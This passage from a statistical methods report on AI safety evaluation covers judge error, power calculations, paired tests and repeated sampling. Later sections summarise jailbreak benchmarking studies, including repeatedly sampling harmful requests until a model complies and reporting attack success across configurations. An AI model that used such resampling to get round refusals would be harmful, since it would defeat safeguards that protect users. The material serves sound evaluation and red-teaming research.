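Adding prompts does not reduce the system-by-judge error, which comes from judges' leanings for or against particular models. Suppose these leanings have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With one judge, they alone give the difference between two models a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. Two equally safe models could then differ by up to 2.8 points and still be within the usual 95% range, even with a million prompts. Using four independent judges would halve that 2.8-point limit to 1.4 points.

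Anand measured the components with 42 systems (14 models with three sets of instructions each), nine judges and three repeats. The judges scored responses from 0 to 5 on prompts from three public sets of general requests, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and on a fourth set that he chose because its prompts separated systems well. He expressed the result as a reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems, and used the conventional target of 0.8. As the number of prompts grows, reliability with one judge approaches a ceiling:

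ceiling = V(system)/(V(system) + V(system × judge))

With all nine judges, the ceiling for a single judge ranged from 0.60 on MT-Bench to 0.79 on Arena-Hard, so one judge could not reach 0.8 on any of the four sets. Three of the nine were included only to test the method, and one of those was deliberately weak. With only the other six, all current models, the ceiling was 0.798 on MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three sets. On MT-Bench, it took five judges to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts.

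The formula implies a ceiling, but the ceiling's height is uncertain. The 95% interval for MT-Bench's 0.798 runs from 0.68 to 0.87, and each set contributed only 17 to 42 prompts. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions for judges, one version of the analysis gave 860 as the number of prompts needed with one judge, and in another version no number was enough. His result for a reliability of 0.75, that two judges with 30 prompts did as well as one judge with 77, is more stable because 0.75 is further from the ceiling.

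Asking judges to choose the better of two responses made more difference than adding judges. They favoured particular systems much less, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so the evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders.

None of these prompts tested safety, and a yes-or-no safety label is a different task from a score out of 5. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on safety scores in *When No Benchmark Exists*. In their tests, one model played a user in eight Norwegian scenarios, the model under test responded, and a third model judged the conversation. The model under test accounted for the largest part of the variance, but the simulated user and the judge each accounted for about half as much. They argue that most of the judge's effect cancels when models are compared, but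 their analysis can't confirm this because it has no system-by-judge term.

They also found that small judges can miss severe failures. A judge with 4 billion parameters gave a low or passing severity to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high. Two larger judges, with 35 and 122 billion parameters, did so for about 10% of them.

An evaluator can use more judges without collecting more judgements. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) rotates five judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses. On MT-Bench, with five judgements per question, a single judge put the wrong model first in 51% of simulated evaluations, and rotation cut this to 20%. The average of all five judges was treated as correct, so an error they all share would not show up. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found such errors on several harmful requests, where its four judges agreed almost unanimously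 but contradicted the human labels.

### More prompts or more ratings of each prompt

People disagree about safety too, so an evaluator with a limited budget for human labels has to choose between labelling more items and collecting more ratings of each. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, using datasets of human ratings of how toxic or offensive a text was. The Stanford Toxicity dataset has 107,620 items and the test set of MultiDomain Agreement has 3,057, but both have only five ratings per item.

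Five ratings are too few to show how opinions about a single item vary. Homan and colleagues therefore assumed a shape for the distribution of opinions, fitted it to the real data and simulated as many ratings as they needed. They then compared two simulated models, one that matched the human ratings and a distorted copy of it.

With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 ratings per item to find a significant difference in mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's ratings and people's. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than adding items. Adding items worked better when they instead counted the items on which one model came closer to the human ratings than the other.

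If the total number of labelled responses is fixed, the variance formula from the pilot always gives a lower variance for an average unsafe rate with more prompts than with more responses per prompt, which is not the case for mean absolute error. The advice to collect dozens of ratings applies to benchmarks that compare a model with the spread of human opinion. The simulation also treated every rating as independent, so it left out the consistent errors of a strict rater who labels many items.

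### Correcting the rates with hand labels

Some measures of a judge's reliability need no human labels, but they can't show how accurate the judge is. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, computed one of them, KR-20, on a judge's verdicts and on error-free verdicts for the same answers. KR-20 was 0.52 for both, although the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects points.

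To estimate these errors, the evaluator draws one random sample from the responses the judge flagged and another from those it didn't, for each model. Sampling only flagged responses would leave out the unsafe ones the judge missed, and a simple random sample would contain few unsafe responses. If the judge may do worse on some hazard categories, the sample should cover each of those categories.

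People should label the sample without seeing the judge's label or the model's name, and their labels should be checked too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked 84 responses where the judge disagreed with the first human label, and sided with the judge on 18. Rechecking only the disagreements favours the judge, because it misses cases where the judge and the first labeller made the same mistake. The evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

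Suppose a model has given one response to each of 5,000 prompts, and the judge flags 193 of them, or 3.9%. The evaluator labels 100 of the flagged responses and 500 of the other 4,807 by hand, and finds 49 unsafe responses in the first sample and 1 in the second. Scaling up to all 5,000 responses gives about 95 unsafe responses that the judge caught and 10 that it missed. The judge's sensitivity on this model is therefore about 91% and its specificity about 98%.

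The sample counts need to be scaled up before calculating the error rates, because the raw counts would give a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 91%, which would make the corrected unsafe rate negative. The false negative rate should also be calculated as a share of the unsafe responses, and the false positive rate as a share of the safe ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, but divides both counts by all 270 hand-labelled responses. Its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

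The Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978, turns an observed rate into a corrected one:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, it gives 2.1%, the same as adding the 95 caught and 10 missed responses and dividing by 5,000.

The evaluator needs to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model. If the evaluator applied the first model's specificity of 98% to the two equally safe models that scored 3.9% and 6.8%, the corrected rates would be 2.0% and 5.2%, and the false gap would grow from 2.9 to 3.2 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the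 interval for the difference excluded zero. Fiedler suggests sharing error rates only after checking that J is similar for both models, which requires hand-labeled answers from each.

The number of hand labels also limits the precision of the corrected rate. In the example, the rate's standard error is about 0.3 points, and the 600 hand labels account for about four-fifths of the variance. Testing more prompts would therefore help little without more hand labels. If a second model had the same standard error and the two estimates were independent, the corrected rates would have to differ by about 0.8 points for the difference to be significant.

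Fiedler calculates the interval for a difference with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. For each resample, Fiedler draws prompts with replacement, keeping both models' responses to a prompt together, redraws the hand-labelled responses, and corrects both rates again. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting differences.

The bootstrap is unreliable when the hand-labelled sample contains very few of the judge's misses. In the example, the one missed response adds 0.2 points to the corrected rate, and three would add 0.6. If the sample contained no misses, no resample would contain any, and the interval would not include the uncertainty about whether the judge misses anything. The evaluator would then need to label more of the unflagged responses.

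## Calculating the number of prompts and samples per prompt

After measuring the variances in a pilot and checking the judge, the evaluator can calculate how large the main study has to be. The calculation accounts for random variation in the choice of prompts and in the responses, but not for consistent errors by the judge.

### The formula for comparing two models

To compare models A and B, an evaluator can send both the same n prompts, take K samples per prompt from each, and subtract B's unsafe rate from A's on every prompt. The average of these differences estimates the gap between their unsafe rates.

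Its variance has three parts. The true gap varies from prompt to prompt, because A may be much less safe than B on one prompt and equally safe on the next. In this calculation, ω² is the variance of that true difference, not of one model's unsafe probability. Chance in the responses adds σ²A/K for model A and σ²B/K for model B. The standard error is therefore

standard error of the difference = √((ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K)/n)

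The pilot gives this ω² if the evaluator applies the four-step method to the differences and subtracts (σ²A + σ²B)/K in the last step.

With a 5% false positive rate, an observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short of the threshold half the time, and the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The smallest difference that the study detects with 80% power, δ, is therefore 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives the formula that Miller published:

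n = (z for α/2 + z for β)² × (ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K)/δ²

Here α is the false positive rate and β is the chance of missing a true difference of size δ, so the power is 1 − β. For the usual settings of α = 0.05 and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. For 90% power the square is 10.5, which means about a third more prompts.

Halving δ quadruples the number of prompts needed, so the choice of δ matters more than any other input. It should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which model a hospital buys. The difference observed in the pilot is a poor choice because a small pilot can easily overstate the true difference.

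### A safety comparison worked through

Suppose model A has an unsafe rate of 5% and model B of 3%, so δ is 0.02. The pilot gives an ω² of 0.010 and a σ² of 0.024 for A and 0.015 for B. With one sample per prompt, the three variances add up to 0.049, and n is 7.85 × 0.049/0.0004, or about 962 prompts. Larger values of K give smaller numbers of prompts:

| Samples per prompt from each model (K) | Prompts needed | Responses per model |
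|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 962 |
| 2 | 579 | 1,158 |
| 5 | 350 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 273 | 2,730 |
| Unlimited | 197 | Unlimited |

Taking five samples per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed by almost two-thirds, but the number can't go below 197 however many samples the study takes. The gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and only adding prompts reduces the resulting uncertainty. With 100 prompts, the smallest gap the study could detect with 80% power would be 2.8 points even with unlimited samples, so it couldn't detect a 2-point gap at that power.

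This minimum applies only to the generalised score. For the fixed-benchmark score, ω² drops out, and each model needs about 766 responses in total. A benchmark of 200 prompts would reach that with four samples per prompt.

The floor also makes a study with few prompts depend heavily on the pilot's estimate of ω². If the true value were 0.015 instead of 0.010, the required number of prompts would rise from 962 to 1,060 (10%) at K = 1, and from 350 to 448 (28%) at K = 5. An evaluator who plans to use many samples per prompt should therefore add a proportionally larger margin to the number of prompts.

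### The smallest difference an existing benchmark can detect

Often the benchmark already exists and n is fixed. Solving the formula for δ then gives the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (z for α/2 + z for β) × √((ω² + σ²A/K + σ²B/K)/n)

Miller's example has 198 questions, with an ω² of 1/9 and a σ² of 1/6 for each model. Miller reports a minimum detectable effect of 13.2 points with one sample per question (K = 1) and 7.5 points with ten. With 198 questions, the results should be 13.3 and 7.6 points; the published figures match 200 questions. Unlimited samples would reduce the effect to 6.6 points, so increasing K from 1 to 10 achieves most of the possible reduction.

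Miller also suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from an example with an ω² of 1/9, a δ of 3 points and no sampling variance, which requires 969 questions. With one sampled response per question, the same example would require about 3,900.

Researchers in language technology rarely calculated power before running a study, though those in psychology and medicine had long done so. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) looked at 14 papers that tested models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On SST-2, a GLUE test with 1,821 sentences, they estimated that a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1 point for the comparison to have 80% power. The papers that claimed an improvement on SST-2 reported an average gain of 0.57 points. They estimated that only 46% of the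 comparisons they collected had enough power, and suggested retiring the smallest test sets.

A study with low power also exaggerates the differences it detects. Suppose the evaluator in the safety example used 200 prompts with one sample each. The standard error would be 1.6 points, and the study would have only a 25% chance of detecting the true gap of 2 points. The observed gap would have to exceed 3.1 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the true gap by more than half. Card and colleagues point out that significant results from low-power studies can also have the wrong sign.

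Researchers who test how well models answer questions about long videos often use a few hundred questions and claim gains of 1 to 5 points. But in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) found that the minimum detectable effect with 200 questions was between 8.3 and 10.4 points. Lin also drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from a full set of 900, and in 35.8% of them the method that did better on the full set did worse.

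Safety test suites can also have too few prompts to detect a change in harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight suites to detect a halving of a model's harm rate. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts. At 1%, the power was 15% for XSTest, 19% for HarmBench, 23% for AdvBench and 59% for SafetyBench. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model version if the versions answer different prompts. Lower rates need other methods.

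Some safety studies now publish their minimum detectable effects. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often AI agents that operate a computer leak private information, reports 11.7 points for its main study, with 117 cases per group, and 17.2 points for a smaller one with 50. A 5-point difference in either study would therefore mean little. The paper also calculates power from the differences it observed, and reports more than 99.7% for its four main comparisons. Card and colleagues advise against this, because a difference that is large by luck will also make the power look high.

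### Giving both models the same prompts

The formula assumes a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same prompts. In the safety example, the true unsafe probability has a between-prompt variance of 0.0235 for model A and 0.0141 for model B. If the models answered different prompts, these variances would sum to 0.0376. When they answer the same prompts, the variation they share cancels, which leaves the example's ω² of 0.010. This value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76 between the two models' probabilities.

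Without pairing, each model would need 1,504 prompts instead of 962 at K = 1, and 738 instead of 197 with unlimited samples. Pairing saves a larger share of the prompts when K is large because it cancels the difficulty that the models share but does not reduce the randomness in each model's responses.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests such as coding and mathematics. When both models in a pair answered the same questions, randomness in their responses usually added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several responses per question helped a lot. In one example, a model solves half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval. If two models answer different questions, with one response per question, their scores have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Using the same questions or averaging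 responses lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A true gap equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. To detect a gap 80% of the time without pairing or averaging, the gap would have to be about 15.5 points instead of 11.

Wang also found a rule of thumb that can be used before running a pilot. With one sample per question, the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. For the model with an unsafe rate of 5%, that is 0.0475, which gives 932 prompts instead of 962. The rule may be less accurate for other pairs of models, because Wang's tests measured ability, and two models trained to refuse in different ways may fail on different prompts. In the worst realistic case, where their failures are unrelated, the variance would be 0.077.

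### McNemar's test for one response per prompt

With one sample per prompt, each prompt has four possible outcomes: both models are safe, both are unsafe, only A is unsafe, or only B is unsafe. Prompts on which the models agree don't help to tell which one is safer. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which they disagree, called discordant pairs. If b is the number of prompts where only A is unsafe and c is the number where only B is, the test statistic is

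(b − c)²/(b + c)

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84.

With 962 prompts in the safety example, the evaluator should expect about 33 prompts where only A is unsafe and 14 where only B is, which gives a statistic of 19²/47, or about 7.7. The comparison depends entirely on these 47 discordant pairs, about 5% of the benchmark, so a judge that mislabels a few of them could change the result. Checking them all by hand is a quick precaution, though it won't find prompts where the judge made the same mistake on both models.

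The 3.84 threshold relies on an approximation that is poor when there are few discordant pairs. The exact version of the test treats each discordant pair as the toss of a fair coin and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, used the exact test to plan a fairness benchmark for Iraq. They will send a model pairs of requests that differ only in the community named, such as two governorates, and count the discordant pairs, where it refuses one request and answers the other. They assumed that 30% of pairs would be discordant, which gives nine of the 30 pairs they first planned. With nine discordant pairs, the test would have 80% power only if about 91% of the refusals in them fell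 on the same side. They raised the total to 50 pairs, which lowers that share to 84%. Detecting a model that refuses one community three times as often as the other takes about 30 discordant pairs, so their benchmark will still miss most moderate bias.

McNemar's test doesn't apply directly when there is more than one sample per prompt (K > 1), because each prompt then has a rate instead of a label. The evaluator can instead calculate the difference between the two models' rates on each prompt, then divide the average difference by its standard error, estimated from how much the differences vary across prompts, to get a test statistic. A sign-flip permutation test needs fewer assumptions. If the two models were equally safe on every prompt, each difference would be equally likely to favour either model. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random thousands of times. The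 p-value is the share of flipped datasets with an average gap at least as large as the observed one.

### Why nK responses are not nK observations

If an evaluator uses 350 prompts with five samples each and treats the 1,750 responses per model as independent, the standard error of the difference comes out as √(0.049/1,750), or 0.53 points. The correct figure is √(0.0178/350), or 0.71 points. If the two models had the same average unsafe rate, a test using the smaller figure would find a significant difference about 15% of the time instead of 5%. This rate rises with the number of samples per prompt, reaching about 37% with 20 samples.

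The same mistake at the planning stage makes a study too small. An evaluator who replaces the 962 prompts from the K = 1 calculation with 193 prompts and five samples each collects about the same number of responses, but the power falls from 80% to about 55%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website for coding practice, with two prompt templates. For single scores, intervals that counted all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on those 99. The first error depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance that comes from the problems rather than from chance in the runs. Repeating each problem K times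 makes the variance 1 + (K − 1)ρ times as large as it would be with independent runs, a factor called the design effect. With a typical ρ of 0.74 and five runs, the factor is about 4, so the correct interval is about twice as wide.

### Prompts that share a template

Prompts written from the same template aren't independent either, and clustered standard errors allow for this. The evaluator subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, sums the results within each template, squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. The standard error is large when prompts from the same template deviate from the average in the same direction. If they are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

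The size of the adjustment varies between benchmarks. In Miller's measurements on real models, clustering raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, which has 3,498 reading questions about 1,045 passages, and by 88% on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. A safety benchmark that includes each prompt in several languages has the same structure as MGSM.

The evaluator also has to allow for clusters when choosing n. Suppose the prompts in the safety example come in groups of five per template, and half of ω² is common to all prompts in a group. This shared 0.005 counts five times, so the variance rises from 0.010 + 0.039/K to 0.030 + 0.039/K. At K = 1, the study needs 271 templates, or 1,355 prompts, instead of 962. At K = 5, it needs 149 templates, or 745 prompts, instead of 350. Clustering raises the number of prompts by a larger proportion at higher K because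 repeated samples reduce sampling noise but not the variance that prompts share. If new templates cost no more, it is better to write one prompt for each of many templates than many prompts for each of a few.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few templates. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts built from eight templates provides little evidence about how models would perform on a ninth, and no formula can supply the missing evidence.

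### Whether to buy prompts or samples

When new prompts are free, one sample per prompt is always the best design for a generalised score. In the table for the safety example, the number of responses needed per model rises from 962 at K = 1 to 2,730 at K = 10. New prompts are free for an evaluator who uses part of a large benchmark, because the unused prompts already exist.

New prompts usually cost money, since someone has to write and check them. Let the cost ratio be the price of a new prompt divided by the price of one more sample from both models, including the judge's labels. The total cost in units of that sample price is n × (cost ratio + K). If σ² stands for σ²A + σ²B, the number of prompts n is proportional to ω² + σ²/K. Multiplying the two gives

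cost is proportional to ω² × cost ratio + σ² + ω² × K + σ² × cost ratio/K

The first two terms don't depend on K. The third rises with K and the fourth falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

cheapest K = √(cost ratio × σ²/ω²)

In the safety example, σ²/ω² is 3.9. If a prompt costs as much as ten samples, the cheapest K is √39, or about 6. The study then needs 324 prompts and costs 5,184 units, compared with 10,582 at K = 1. The cost changes little near the minimum. It is 5,250 units at K = 5 and 5,460 at K = 10, so an evaluator doesn't need to know the cost ratio precisely. If people label every response by hand, each sample costs more, so the cost ratio and the best K both fall.

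Because K is a whole number, K = 1 is cheaper than K = 2 when the cost ratio times σ²/ω² is below 2. In the safety example, that requires a new prompt to cost less than about half as much as a pair of samples. K = 1 is also best if the models answer at temperature 0 and give nearly the same response every time, since σ² is then close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula for a single model's score. In their data, σ²/ω² was about 0.28, and they conclude that repeated runs are worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response. However, the formula gives K = 1 at that ratio, and two runs become cheaper than one only when the ratio exceeds about seven.

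Zhou and colleagues also calculated that unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. About 80% of the problems were so easy or so hard for a model that all five runs gave the same result. These findings are compatible with Wang's because Wang measured differences between models, where the difficulty that models share cancels out, while Zhou and colleagues measured single scores. They also used a temperature of 0.3, which makes responses more consistent than the higher settings that many products use. An evaluator who wants to rank models should therefore calculate K from the variances of the difference between models' scores, which will usually justify more repeats than the variances of one model's score.

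Once every prompt in the benchmark has been used, new wordings are often a better use of extra calls than more repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* compared ways of spending a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the questions accounted for 80% of the variance. Three repeats of every question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot, which added questions until it had used all 200, then added new wordings. A plan with one response per question stopped improving once the questions ran out. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, found that 20 wordings with five repeats had more statistical power than five wordings with 20 repeats for nearly every model.

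### Giving some prompts more samples than others

An evaluator who needs only the fixed-benchmark score can use fewer samples by repeating some prompts more than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends Neyman allocation, a method from survey statistics that samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its responses. The evaluator first takes a few samples of every prompt to estimate the standard deviations, then divides the remaining budget accordingly.

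In the pilot of 100 prompts with 10 samples each, 80 prompts never got an unsafe response. Under Neyman allocation, those 80 would receive no more samples and the other 20 would share the rest. If the 20 prompts received all 1,000 responses, the standard error of the fixed-benchmark score would be under 0.3 points instead of 0.6. That figure is too optimistic, because some of the 80 prompts may get an unsafe response one time in 20 and have got none in the pilot by chance. The evaluator should therefore keep sampling them at a lower rate. Neyman allocation barely reduces the standard error of the generalised score, because most of that score's uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

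*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs fewer runs when models answer consistently. It estimates the result of a planned evaluation of 880 coding tasks with five runs each from 1,100 runs instead of 4,400. The evaluator runs every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs rarely disagree, the other runs of each task probably agree too, and the evaluator can report a narrower interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs. The median reduction was 30.6%. The intervals apply only to one model's score on the planned runs, not to its performance on new tasks.

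### Simulating the study when the formula fails

The formula assumes that the average difference follows a normal distribution and that the evaluator will test it with a simple standard error. Neither assumption holds well when there are few unsafe responses, or when the evaluator labels prompts by majority vote or corrects for judge errors before comparing models. In those cases, the evaluator can estimate power by simulation, applying the general method described by Card and colleagues in five steps.

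1. Choose a true unsafe probability for each model on each of n simulated prompts, using the averages, variances and correlation from the pilot. Make the average gap equal to δ.
2. Generate K responses per prompt from each model with these probabilities.
3. Add the complications of the real study, such as templates with shared effects or a judge that mislabels responses at the measured rates.
4. Run the exact test planned for the real data and record whether it finds a significant difference in the right direction.
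5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times. The share of successes is the power.

If the power is below the target, the evaluator raises n or K and runs the simulation again. The evaluator should also run the simulation with δ set to zero. If the test then finds a significant difference in much more than 5% of the simulated studies, the test is wrong, for example because it counts the nK responses as independent.

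Even in the plain safety example, with 962 prompts and one sample each, the exact McNemar test has about 77% power rather than the 80% given by the formula, because the number of discordant pairs is a whole number and the exact test is conservative.

*NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, includes two methods of power analysis. Chandrahas's newer library reads the output files of common language model evaluation programs, runs paired tests and resamples whole clusters of responses to get correct intervals. Its quick power formula assumes the two models answered different prompts, so it gives about 1,500 prompts for the safety example instead of 962. The library also offers a simulation in which the user sets how many prompts are equally hard for both models, but Chandrahas describes that setting as a simplification and its results as indicative. An evaluator with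 pilot data can get a better estimate by drawing prompts from the pilot and keeping both models' responses to each prompt together.

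## What safety studies found about repeating each prompt

The formulas in the previous section give the K to use when comparing two models' average unsafe rates. Safety researchers have also tested the effect of repeating prompts many times, and their advice ranges from three samples per prompt to about 50. Their advice differs mainly because some studies estimate the label a prompt usually gets, others the probability that a response fails, and others a model's position on a safety scale, and each of these takes a different number of samples.

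### The label that a prompt usually gets

Larsen ran the 876 harmful requests at temperature 0, as described earlier, and at three higher temperatures, up to 1. Each of the four models answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each temperature. (A seed fixes the sequence of random draws.) A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen treated the most common label among a prompt's 20 responses as correct, then drew smaller sets from those responses and checked how often their majority label matched it.

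One response matched on 92.5% of prompts, three on 95.1%, five on 96.3% and ten on 97.8%. Larsen therefore recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more before deciding whether to deploy a model.

These percentages are somewhat too high, because the responses in each small set were also used to determine the reference label. A set of all 20 responses matches the label by definition. The problem is worse in Larsen's analysis of single temperatures, where the reference label comes from only five responses. Suppose a prompt gets an unsafe response exactly half the time, so that neither label is right. Three of the five responses, chosen at random, will still have the same majority as all five 81% of the time.

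The percentages also average over many prompts on which repeated sampling makes no difference. Llama 3.1 8B got the same label all 20 times on 68% of the prompts. On the other 32%, one response missed the majority label about 23% of the time, three missed it 15% of the time and ten missed it 7%. Most of the instability came from 112 requests involving copyrighted material. On 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were that unstable. A benchmark without copyright requests would probably need fewer repeats.

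Larsen ran the sample-size analysis on one model, but the other results allow a similar estimate for all four. Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that have the majority label, which is also the chance that a randomly drawn response has that label. The index averaged 94.6% over the four models with three labels. With two labels, it averaged 96.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe and 97.6% when they counted as safe. A single response would therefore differ from the majority's safe-or-unsafe label on about 3% of prompts.

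The choice of judge mattered more than the number of samples. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses from two of the models. The judges disagreed on 10.9% of the responses, while the label of a single response differed from the majority label on 7.5% of prompts.

How often a majority label is wrong depends on the prompt's true unsafe probability p. With three samples, the majority is unsafe if at least two responses are, which has a probability of

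3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability p. If p is 20%, the correct majority label is "safe", and three samples get it wrong 10% of the time. If p is 5%, the error rate is less than 1%. If p is 40%, it is 35%, and bringing it down to 5% takes about 65 samples. Majority labels therefore take few samples for clear prompts and many more for borderline ones. Even a correct label doesn't show how often the model answers harmfully, since a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in five counts as safe.

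### Rankings from one run and from three

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, a study outside safety, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated runs change a ranking. They ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7, in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Ten of the 12 single-run leaderboards ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority result of all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals.

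These reversals don't make a strong case for repetition, because eight models form 28 pairs and a single near tie is enough to produce a reversal. Going from one run to three didn't change which differences between models were statistically significant, and it reduced the standard error by only about 5%. The reversals therefore happened between models that were too close to separate with 105 problems.

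### The chance of at least one failure

A score that counts any failure rises with the number of tries. If each response to a prompt is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe response in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three samples have a 14% chance of including at least one failure, and it takes 59 samples to raise that chance to 95%. At a 1% failure rate, reaching 95% takes 299 samples.

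In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model, at a temperature of 0.8 and without any jailbreak. With one response per request, their judge model found no unsafe responses. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one unsafe response for half of the requests.

The two results are compatible. If every request had the same chance of about 0.7% of getting an unsafe response, half of the requests would fail at least once in 100 tries, and 50 single responses would contain no failures about 70% of the time.

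A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of safe responses would produce the same result for a model that never fails. In a check they describe as informal, the researchers read the responses themselves and estimated that 42% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. A simpler test that searched for refusal phrases gave 100%, because it also counted incoherent text as harmful.

The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always responds unsafely to 5% of the prompts and never to the others, while model B has a 1% chance of responding unsafely to any prompt. With one sample per prompt, B looks five times safer. After six tries, B has failed at least once on 5.9% of the prompts, while A is still at 5%. After 100 tries, B is at 63%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the share of prompts with at least one failure against the number of tries, which would show where the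 curves for two such models cross.

Larsen found that 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs across the four models produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. For half of these 454 pairs, the expected number of tries before the first success was two or fewer. That figure excludes the pairs that never produced full compliance in 20 responses, some of which would have done so with more tries.

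The same reasoning applies to settings other than the number of tries. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue that researchers who test an attack in several configurations should report the average success rate and the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeded, as well as the best result. In one of their tests, the success rate was 69% for the best of nine configurations and 40% on average, and at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of prompts. The last figure cannot fall as researchers add configurations, so it means little unless they report how many they tried.

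### The average failure rate after 3 samples and after 100

Broadwater (2026) argued in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that shallow testing hides real differences between models. The method borrows from engineering, where manufacturers stress a product to make its faults appear sooner. Broadwater used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, taking five from each of 18 risk categories. In the shallow test, four models answered each prompt 3 times at temperature 0. In the deep test, they answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

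In the shallow test, a safe and coherent response scored 1, one that did not refuse clearly scored 0.5, and a harmful or incoherent one scored 0. GPT-OSS 20B averaged 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B averaged 0.978, so they looked almost equally safe. In the deep test at temperature 0, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures, so Gemma failed 2.5 times as often.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, while most of Gemma's were responses that didn't clearly refuse:

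| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful responses, unclear refusals and incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

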